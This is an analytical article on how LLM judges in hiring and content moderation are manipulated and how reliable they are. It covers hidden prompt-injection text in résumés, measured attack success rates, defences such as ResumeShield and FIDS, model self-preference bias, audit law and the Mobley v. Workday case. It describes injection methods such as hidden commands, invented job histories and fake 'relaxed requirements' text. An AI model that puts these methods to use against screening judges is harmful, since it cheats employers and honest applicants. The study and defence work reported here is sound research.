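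About 60% of the commands combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then supplying a verdict. Another 28% were as simple as "Hire Me". These resemble the prompts that some researchers hid in papers sent to peer review in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found none of the optimised strings common in laboratory attacks, as one would expect from applicants who can't query the judge. But they may have missed some, because such strings are harder to recognise as manipulation.

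Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hiding data to hiding commands because data works on more systems. Many screening products first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job requirements. This sorting may drop a hidden command, but it can put a hidden list of programming languages in the skills field.

Hiding text in résumés is also older than LLM screening. The cases from 2019 were mainly data injection, probably aimed at software that searched for keywords. Calling all these cases "prompt injection" makes the problem look newer than it is.

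### The rise in 2024 and the fall that followed

In the ATS collection, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The share in the Applicant Match collection also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, which is hard to reconcile with this fall in the share. The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the Applicant Match system kept rising because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell. Clubic reports that this number increased sevenfold between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. If that is right, and the share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Reviewers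 would have more flagged files to check, but the increase doesn't mean that applicants had become more likely to cheat.

Zhang and colleagues think publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. They have no direct evidence for either explanation. The publicity was mostly about commands, which few applicants used, but tips about hidden text in general could have spread at the same time.

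Differences between groups of applicants are small. In the Applicant Match collection, HCD flagged 1.26% of people with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's. The gap is about the size of HCD's false alarm rate, so a difference in résumé templates could explain it. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use such figures to screen people.

### Why recruiters report anything from 1% to 10%

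Figures from recruiting companies are much less consistent. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup said it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, a careers blog post, cites surveys in which 40% of candidates claim to use prompt injection.

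Leaming told Dodds that ManpowerGroup's 10% figure applied only to résumés scanned by a new AI system called Sophie, and that the share across all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". That share could still be several times the hireEZ figure.

The companies may also be counting different things. ManpowerGroup counts hidden text, while Zhang and colleagues count it only when it looks like deliberate manipulation. In their data, the formatting rules alone flagged about 2% of résumés, and GPT-5 then classified roughly half of these as accidental, such as decorative text or fragments of a watermark. A company that used only the rules would report about twice the prevalence from the same files.

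False alarms could account for much more. If 1% of résumés were manipulated, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 9% of honest ones would flag about 10% overall. Neither company gave the press a precision figure for its detector, so we can't tell how much of the gap false alarms explain. The applicants also differ. Greenhouse told Dodds that it saw higher rates in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity jobs.

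The survey figure is the least reliable of these. People may answer yes because they pasted keywords from a job advert into the visible text, or because they used a chatbot to write the résumé. If 40% of applicants were hiding text, hireEZ's detectors must have missed nearly all of them, and the audit of 100 unflagged files would almost certainly have found some.

### Whether the text wins interviews

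In the best-known success story, reported by The Star, an unnamed recent psychology graduate got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. If the seven interviews had been spread randomly over the 90 applications, the chance of at least six falling in the second batch would have been about 1 in 200. But a great many people have tried this, and reporters look for striking cases. The jobs and the time of year may also have differed between the two batches.

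Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden prompt to his résumé, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. Another recruiter found Tom Oliver's hidden command by changing all the text in his résumé to black, and Oliver didn't get the job. Natalie Park, a recruiter for Commercetools, said she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants who use it.

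People in the industry disagree about whether hidden text works. Fortune (2024) quoted Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, as saying that white text works but might explain only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. Less than a year later, his colleague Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been okay two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". Leaming runs the system that is supposed to catch the text, so we would expect him to say this. ManpowerGroup's software had also recently missed a command to always rank a candidate called Adrian first.

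Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, gave Dodds a better reason for doubt. Modern systems look for evidence of particular skills, so an effective prompt would need to reflect the recruiter's criteria, and an applicant who knew those could tailor the visible résumé instead. In People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, a human resources director adds that recruiters often review applications in batches and stop when they have enough suitable people. But if the software ranks the batch, stopping early makes a high rank more valuable.

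### What hidden text does to a judge in the laboratory

Controlled tests can at least show whether adding hidden text to a résumé improves its verdict. For *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts, paired each candidate with jobs similar to their experience, and drew 150 pairs for the test. The judge labelled each candidate as not a match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the label.

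The study tested four kinds of hidden text: a single command asserting a strong match, a list of keywords from the advert, an invented job history, and a claim that the employer had relaxed the requirements. Each was inserted in four places: the start of the "About" section, the end of that section, fields such as the candidate's name, and the end of the résumé. The table gives the attack success rate for some of the judges, averaged over the four places.

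| Judge | Command | Keywords | Invented job history | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
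| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Hidden keywords are the most common trick in the hireEZ files, but they had the least effect on most of these judges. Some of the lowest figures could be partly noise, because a judge at the default settings may also change its label by chance. The judges also read each résumé as a whole. Hidden keywords may work better on a product that sorts skills into fields and counts matches, a type of product Mu and colleagues didn't test.

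The relaxed requirements were usually the most effective, but comparing them with the one-line command isn't quite fair, because the text was much longer and included several commands, such as to treat every applicant as a strong match. Repetition may have helped as much as the claim that the requirements had been relaxed.

Averaged over all the attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 Mini was about 95% with minimal reasoning and 21% with high reasoning. An employer that turns reasoning down to save money could make its judge far easier to manipulate. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates don't carry over to newer ones.

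The position of the hidden text mattered less. In Mu and colleagues' detailed results, averaged over all 12 model configurations, text in the metadata fields succeeded most often (45% of the time), followed by text at the end of the résumé (42%). They nonetheless conclude that the end was consistently the most vulnerable position.

Many of the pairs were borderline cases that people disagreed on. Three people with experience of hiring for software jobs labelled 61 pairs and all agreed on only 20 (a kappa of 0.12). They unanimously rejected 19 of the candidates. The models rated 5.3% of these as potential or strong matches without an attack, and upgraded 42.2% with one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that hidden text can advance clearly unsuitable candidates as well as those near the cut-off.

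The benefit of hidden text also depends on how many other applicants use it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) summarises an experiment by Baxi and colleagues in which hidden self-promotion reliably improved a candidate's rank when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when the practice became widespread. At a prevalence of 1%, an applicant who used hidden text in a pool of 100 would typically be the only one doing so.

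### Defences and what they cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. One adds a rule to the prompt telling the judge to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, FIDS, trains the judge on 10,000 ordinary conversations with an unrelated instruction inserted, so that it learns to point out instructions that don't belong. The table shows average attack success and the share of candidates with unmanipulated résumés whom the judge rated as potential or strong matches.

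| Defence | Attack success | Honest candidates accepted | Acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% | – |
| Anti-cheating rule | 32.1% | 33.7% | 27% |
| FIDS | 26.8% | 35.9% | 22% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% | 42% |

Using both defenses gives the best protection. But if ten of 1,000 applicants hid text, using both would prevent two or three successful attacks and reject about 190 honest applicants who would otherwise have been accepted.

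The anti-cheating rule might do even worse on real files. Much of the hidden text in the experiment came with web markup and labels such as "HIDDEN_SKILLS", which make it obvious to the judge that the text was hidden. White text from a PDF reaches the judge as ordinary words, with no sign of its colour. FIDS, by contrast, is weak against hidden keywords because it is trained to detect instructions, and it reduced their success only from 16.3% to 12.3%.

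Barach claims much better results for ResumeShield. It removes hidden elements, cleans up disguised characters, deletes phrases that look like commands, and places the rest between markers that label it as data for the judge. On 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with a hidden or visible command, attack success fell from 100% to zero, and the markers alone produced the same result.

The screener in that test was a program, not a language model. Barach wrote it to obey commands outside the markers and ignore those inside them, so the markers were bound to work. Barach acknowledges that a real model would not always ignore the commands inside them. When Li and colleagues tested delimiters on language-model judges, the attack success rate didn't fall. ResumeShield also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 32 clean documents, and a detector that wrongly flags up to 9% of honest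 résumés could plausibly produce the same result.

Barach's more useful finding is that, to avoid detection, an applicant has to reword the command and leave it where a recruiter can read it. The detector missed only four of the 72 commands, all of them reworded and visible. Rewording gets a command past a filter that looks for known phrases, but hidden text can be detected whatever it says.

Removing hidden elements alone cut attack success to 33.3% in Barach's simulation, and the attacks that remained match the three techniques that leave the words on the page. An employer can do the same by giving the judge only the text that is visible when the file is displayed. This seems the most promising defence for résumés, because it works on hidden keywords as well as hidden commands and nobody has to decide whether an applicant meant to cheat. It still needs testing on real files. ResumeShield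 can't yet read PDFs, the format in which Zhang and colleagues found their hidden text, and reading text from page images will introduce some errors. Removing hidden text also doesn't protect against an applicant who lists the same invented skills in visible text.

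## Applicants who use the same model as the employer

An applicant can also influence a judge without hiding or inventing anything, by having a language model write the text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that most LLM judges strongly prefer résumé summaries they wrote to summaries that people wrote. This seems to reward applicants who use the employer's model, but the study's comparisons between models support that much less clearly.

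### One candidate, two summaries

The study started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before LLMs came into wide use. Nine models each read a résumé with its opening summary removed and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, which were shown in random order without the rest of the résumé or a job description.

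Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points. Since a model may simply write better than the applicant, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that controls for features such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé. If β is the effect of the judge having written the text, the remaining bias is:

e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

The first term is the probability that the judge picks its own summary, and the second is the probability that it picks the other one. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 0.91 − 0.09, or 82 percentage points. The researchers also asked people to compare some of the summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the applicant's was better.

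The controls leave a problem because the models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, but the judge saw only the summaries. In one summary, the applicant asked for a customer service job and mentioned a friendly attitude. GPT-4o added a degree, fluency in Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A recruiter who saw only those two summaries might well have preferred GPT-4o's.

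A further test addresses most of this by having the models revise the applicant's own summary, with instructions not to add or remove claims. The table gives the bias in percentage points, with the last column calculated from the published coefficients.

| Judge | New summary written from the résumé | Applicant's summary revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
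| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The lower figures are the better guide to what polishing does. Extra facts probably explain part of the drop for GPT-4o and Qwen, but a revised summary also keeps more of the applicant's own style. A judge with a bias of 49 points still picks its own version about three times in four.

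### Whether it has to be the same model

A judge that prefers its own summary to a person's may favor its own writing in particular or LLM prose in general. The study can't separate these explanations, because no judge compared a person's summary with another model's. Three judges did compare their own summaries with another model's. The table again gives the bias after controls, in points, and a negative figure means the judge preferred the other model's text.

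| Judge | Rival | New summaries | Revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (not significant) | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | −3 (not significant) | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 (not significant) | 6 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself throughout. If the employer used GPT-4o, an applicant would have done better with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-4o. When quality was measured by people's choices, no judge showed significant self-preference against another model, but the sample was small. Llama's estimated self-preference against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a confidence interval from −22 to 47. On this evidence, an applicant gains much more from using a capable model at all than from matching the employer's.

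### The simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 runs in each. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the original summary and once with the judge's version. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average.

Averaged over three judges, the résumés with text written by the judge itself were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and automobiles, but Xu and colleagues don't establish why.

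The size of this effect is unclear because the percentages can be read in two ways. If 60% is a relative difference, the model-written résumés took about 2.5 of the four places. But in the pairwise tests, "more likely" refers to a difference in percentage points. If it does here too, they took 3.5 of the four places, which is a far more serious result.

The simulation also gives the judge an unusual task, which is to compare ten short summaries, five of which describe the same people as the other five. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), which based its design on interviews with companies that use LLMs in hiring, describes a different process. An embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that software can compare their meaning, first retrieves résumés that match a job post. An LLM then summarises them for the recruiter. If the LLM rewrites every summary, the applicant's prose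 may matter less at that stage.

### Two remedies, one of them close to a coin toss

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a judge's preference for its own text over a person's. In the first, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé. In the second, they added two small judges, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and took a majority vote.

| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
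|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The paper claims that both strategies cut the bias by more than half. The vote did so for all three judges, but the instruction did so only for Llama.

The vote's effect on bias is less impressive than it looks, because adding two judges that chose at random would also halve the bias, from 82 to 41 points for GPT-4o. They would both side against the main judge, and so outvote it, a quarter of the time. Llama 3.2 1B may have chosen almost at random, since the measured features of the text explained almost none of its choices. The study reports how much the bias fell but not whether the panel still picked the better summary, so an employer who adopted this remedy could be making its judgments less biased but more random.

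### Newer models, with the CV in view

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with 2026 models, and it finds much smaller effects. The study assumed that every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10.

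When the judges saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 0.45 points above the mean for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 0.53 below it. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12. When they saw only the CV, they scored stronger candidates 2.25 points higher than weaker ones.

Some judges still favored their own letters when they could see the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, scoring its own letters 0.22 above average, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. But the nine judges together rated letters by DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 0.10 to 0.12 above average, so using the same model as the judge added only about a tenth of a point or less.

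Small differences can still decide who gets through. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another, then checked who would make the top 25. When all the letters came from the same model, about two of the stronger candidates lost their places. In the worst pairing, with Llama 3.1 8B writing for the stronger group and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker, the stronger group lost 1.8 more places. With some individual judges, the worst pairings increased the loss by 3.2 places.

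The choice of judge also mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most sensitive to the choice of writer when it saw only the letter, but the least sensitive when it also saw the CV, so a test on letters alone would have misled an employer.

Pagan and colleagues argue that the bias harms poorer applicants, because they can't pay for the leading models and have to run a small one on a laptop. The claim about laptops is doubtful, since most people who don't pay probably use a free chatbot on the web. The candidates in the study also hadn't applied for the jobs. The researchers matched them to jobs by the similarity between CV and advert, which is a rough measure of suitability.

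A second 2026 test looked at unstable verdicts rather than favouritism. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote five résumés for each of 102 synthetic candidates, all with the same facts but one polished as an AI tool would do it. Small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Changing the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of the pairwise results, depending on the model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, AI polish altered 40.4%, even though it was applied to both candidates in each pair.

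These rates somewhat overstate the instability, since a move from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change. Some changes also corrected a mistake. The rates still suggest that giving everyone the same writing tool wouldn't make such a judge consistent.

### When most applicants use the same tool

Applicants rarely know which model will read their application. The name of the software on the form helps little, because some employers leave its AI features off. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports on a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of recruiting software. The company says that 112 of the employers named in applicants' declarations had switched on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 had not. Applicants would therefore struggle to match the employer's model on purpose, though those who use a popular model will often match it by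 chance.

The advantage also depends on how many other applicants have it. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for four places, and users of a favoured model are always 1.6 times as likely to succeed as non-users.

| Applicants using the model | A user's chance | A non-user's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 60% | 38% |
| 5 of 10 | 49% | 31% |
| 9 of 10 | 42% | 26% |
| 10 of 10 | 40% | – |

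When nearly all applicants use the same model as the employer, it hardly helps them, but an applicant who writes without it is worse off than when fewer applicants used it. Applicants therefore have good reason to keep using it.

Human employers can adapt when applicants use AI to write their applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com after it gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. Access to the tool made letters match the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to work histories instead. An LLM judge with a fixed rubric won't make that adjustment by itself. More than any other feature of the letter, the judges in Pagan's experiment rewarded similarity to the job advert, the signal that experienced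 employers had learned to discount.

### Whether polishing is manipulation

Whether a polished résumé counts as a crafted input depends on what the employer wants to know. Clear writing is evidence of a copywriter's ability, at least if the copywriter wrote the résumé, but it is weak evidence of how well someone welds.

People who regard polishing as ordinary presentation can point out that applicants have always used templates, advisers and friends. Nothing is concealed, so a recruiter can read everything the judge read. Help with wording may also bring out real qualifications that a poor writer would have buried. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*. An increase in hires would fit this view, but it would also fit the opposite one.

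The opposing view is that the tool raises an applicant's rank for reasons unrelated to ability. The revised summaries are good evidence for this, because the judges preferred them even though the candidate and the claims were the same. There is also some evidence that AI use harms how well workers are matched to jobs. Pagan and colleagues summarise a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, in which widespread AI use made written applications much less informative and high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. They also report that Wiles and Horton gave AI tools to both sides of a labour market and saw more applications but no better matching.

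An applicant can honestly use a model to polish a résumé, even if résumés become less useful when many applicants do so. It seems wrong to call that applicant a manipulator, particularly when people who write without help are penalized. An applicant who submits dozens of versions to the employer's model and keeps the highest-scoring one is different, because they are searching for the model's errors.

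The fault is easier to find in the judge. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable style features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. An employer can therefore test for the problem by rewriting some past applications with several models and checking whether the shortlist changes.

### What employers and vendors gain

Pagan and colleagues point out that an employer will probably catch a weak candidate at the interview but will never meet a strong one whom the software rejects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the employer interviews 20. If 18 of those 20 are suitable, the judge looks 90% accurate, but it has also rejected 182 suitable people. The employer has little reason to check whether the judge chose fairly among the suitable applicants, because the vacancies will be filled either way.

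The employer also sets the cut-off. Raising it saves interviewers' time immediately, while the harm falls mostly on applicants who never learn why they failed. Even without bad intentions, then, an employer can be satisfied with a judge that an applicant would have good reason to distrust.

A vendor has an interest in how its product is tested. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the better candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs where one was better by design, but changes in presentation altered 29.6% of its pairwise results. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure and omit the second. Chen and Xiao also tested a simple program that searched for the phrases they had used to build the candidates, so it inevitably scored 100% for accuracy and 0% for instability. They treat it only as a check on the benchmark, but a customer who saw its scores in a brochure would have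 no way of knowing that.

*BiasLab* (2026) found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and warns organisations not to rely on an LLM's opinion when deciding whether to use AI in hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading court case concerns whether a vendor can be liable for screening that its customers control. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology assesses only job qualifications, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

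In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective action over age discrimination. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). The start date is more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so much of the disputed screening probably didn't involve an LLM judge.

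On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims against Workday under California's employment law and one plaintiff's disability claim proceed, but dismissed a race claim that another plaintiff had added without permission (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In September the applicants asked for class status, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

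Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday's main arguments are that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged don't include it. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

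The argument that recruiters make the decisions is weaker if the software influences their judgment. *BiasLab* describes an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose from each group at equal rates. Workday's point about missing evidence is harder to dismiss, but applicants can't easily prove that a feature scored them when only the employer and the vendor know whether it was on.

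### What audits and the EU AI Act cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) notes. Under the city's rules, an independent auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

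If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires the employer to publish a summary of the results but does not set a minimum ratio.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability, two of the three grounds in Mobley's original claim. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks capable people. A program that chose at random would have impact ratios close to 1. So would a judge that favoured users of one chatbot, if men and women of every group used that chatbot equally. An employer could pass such an audit without testing how the tool responds to rewritten résumés or hidden instructions.

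The EU AI Act goes further on paper. It classes systems for recruitment and for filtering candidates as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. The supplier must state how accurate the system is and how that was measured. The article sets no minimum figure, so a supplier could choose a flattering test.

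Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make the model err. Hidden commands in a résumé fit that description well. Ordinary polishing probably doesn't, but a judge that reorders applicants when only their wording changes would be hard to reconcile with the duty to perform consistently. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for hiring systems now apply from December 2, 2027.

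## Judging whether content breaks the rules

When an online platform uses an LLM judge for moderation, the judge decides whether a text, such as a user's post or a chatbot's answer, breaks a written rule, not how good it is. The author usually wants the text cleared, but rivals or hostile groups may want it removed.

### How a judge applies a written policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split the task into two steps:

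f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

where x is the text and s the policy. The function h identifies the subject of the text and how severe it is, and g checks whether the policy allows that combination. Their example is the statement that women have historically been discriminated against. It falls under violence and hate, but it is neutral information and so has low severity, and their policy allows it.

A judge can misclassify content because it doesn't know a word in it. One study wrote 194 English prompts, safe and unsafe, about slang and events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10% on average. Unrelated explanations made little difference. A platform could therefore keep an older judge up to date by giving it a glossary of new terms.

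The second step was harder to influence. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges with policies that differed from the usual idea of safety, for example by allowing sexual content. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. A platform with unusual rules may therefore get verdicts based on that boundary instead of its own rules.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its judges assessed records of AI agents' actions under a strict or a lenient version of the same policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32–71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But both versions covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be to count. It may be easier to make a judge more lenient overall than to give it a new list of forbidden subjects.

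Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy, and three annotators checked that its meaning stayed the same. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes caused by rerunning the judge. Moving the exceptions to a section at the front had the largest effect on three of the four small judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no changes beyond those caused by rerunning it. A platform that uses a small judge could therefore alter some verdicts by accident when it tidies up its rules.

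### Who bears each error

In moderation, a false positive is a harmless post that the judge marks as a violation, and its author loses the post and perhaps an audience. A wrongful approval leaves a harmful post online, which mostly harms the people it targets. A stricter judge approves fewer harmful posts but removes more harmless ones.

Some people suffer from both errors. Kath and colleagues summarise research from 2022 in which toxicity classifiers often flagged harmless statements that mentioned minority groups but missed abuse that was only implied. A member of such a group could lose a post about their own life and still have to read insults that avoid slurs. In another study Kath and colleagues cite, LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many texts abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few. These are old models, but replacing one judge with another could still shift the harm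 from one group to another.

Counting removals is not enough to show who is treated unfairly. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues, in which Black and trans users said platforms had removed posts about their experiences even though the posts followed the rules. Conservative users also reported many removals, but their posts had often broken the rules. The survey relied on what users reported and did not study LLM judges.

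An average accuracy figure can also hide differences between topics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

### When the text comes from an attack

Researchers also use LLM judges when testing whether a chatbot can be made to fulfil harmful requests. The judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge rules that the attack worked. Although the attack targets the chatbot, an error by the judge also changes this rate.

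Language model judges often agree well with people on whether content breaks the rules. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether 185 responses complied with unsafe requests. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between human labels and the majority vote of three open models.

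*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports far worse results. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, both as plain requests and using four attack methods. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

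The researchers labelled 2,370 of the answers StrongREJECT had flagged, and paid annotators labelled another 4,272. Only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers (22%) were harmful, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. The paper's percentages for harmful and harmless answers are swapped.

The study then compared four other judges with the human labels on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's classifier. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to plain requests was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and reached 58% for the larger Gemma model.

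Changing the threshold for flagging an answer would not have solved the problem. A useful judge should at least give harmful answers higher scores than harmless ones. The AUROC is the chance that it does so for a random pair of one harmful and one harmless answer, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

The "coin flip" in the title comes partly from how the researchers chose the answers. StrongREJECT had flagged every one of them, so a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag them all and score 50% on the balanced set, however well it did on other material. This selection had also removed most of the easy cases, such as outright refusals. If an attack produced 1,000 answers, a judge that correctly cleared 900 plain refusals but got only half of the other 100 right would be 95% accurate overall.

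This probably explains much of the gap between the study and the higher agreement figures. LlamaGuard-3 itself agreed closely with people in the small test described earlier. The four judges are also specialised models, one of them built on Llama 2, so the results may not apply to the leading general models of 2026. But the study gives good reason not to treat a flag from one of these judges as proof that an attack worked.

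### False alarms that count as successful attacks

Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one of the chatbot's answers to a request. An attacker who tries often enough can then succeed through the judge's errors alone. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

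The table applies this formula to a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer.

| Attempts per request | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Real errors are not independent, so these are not predictions. But Best-of-N, one of the methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, generates up to 10,000 answers per request and selects the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. The researchers correct for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. At a precision of 22%, a reported rate of 80% would fall to about 18%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

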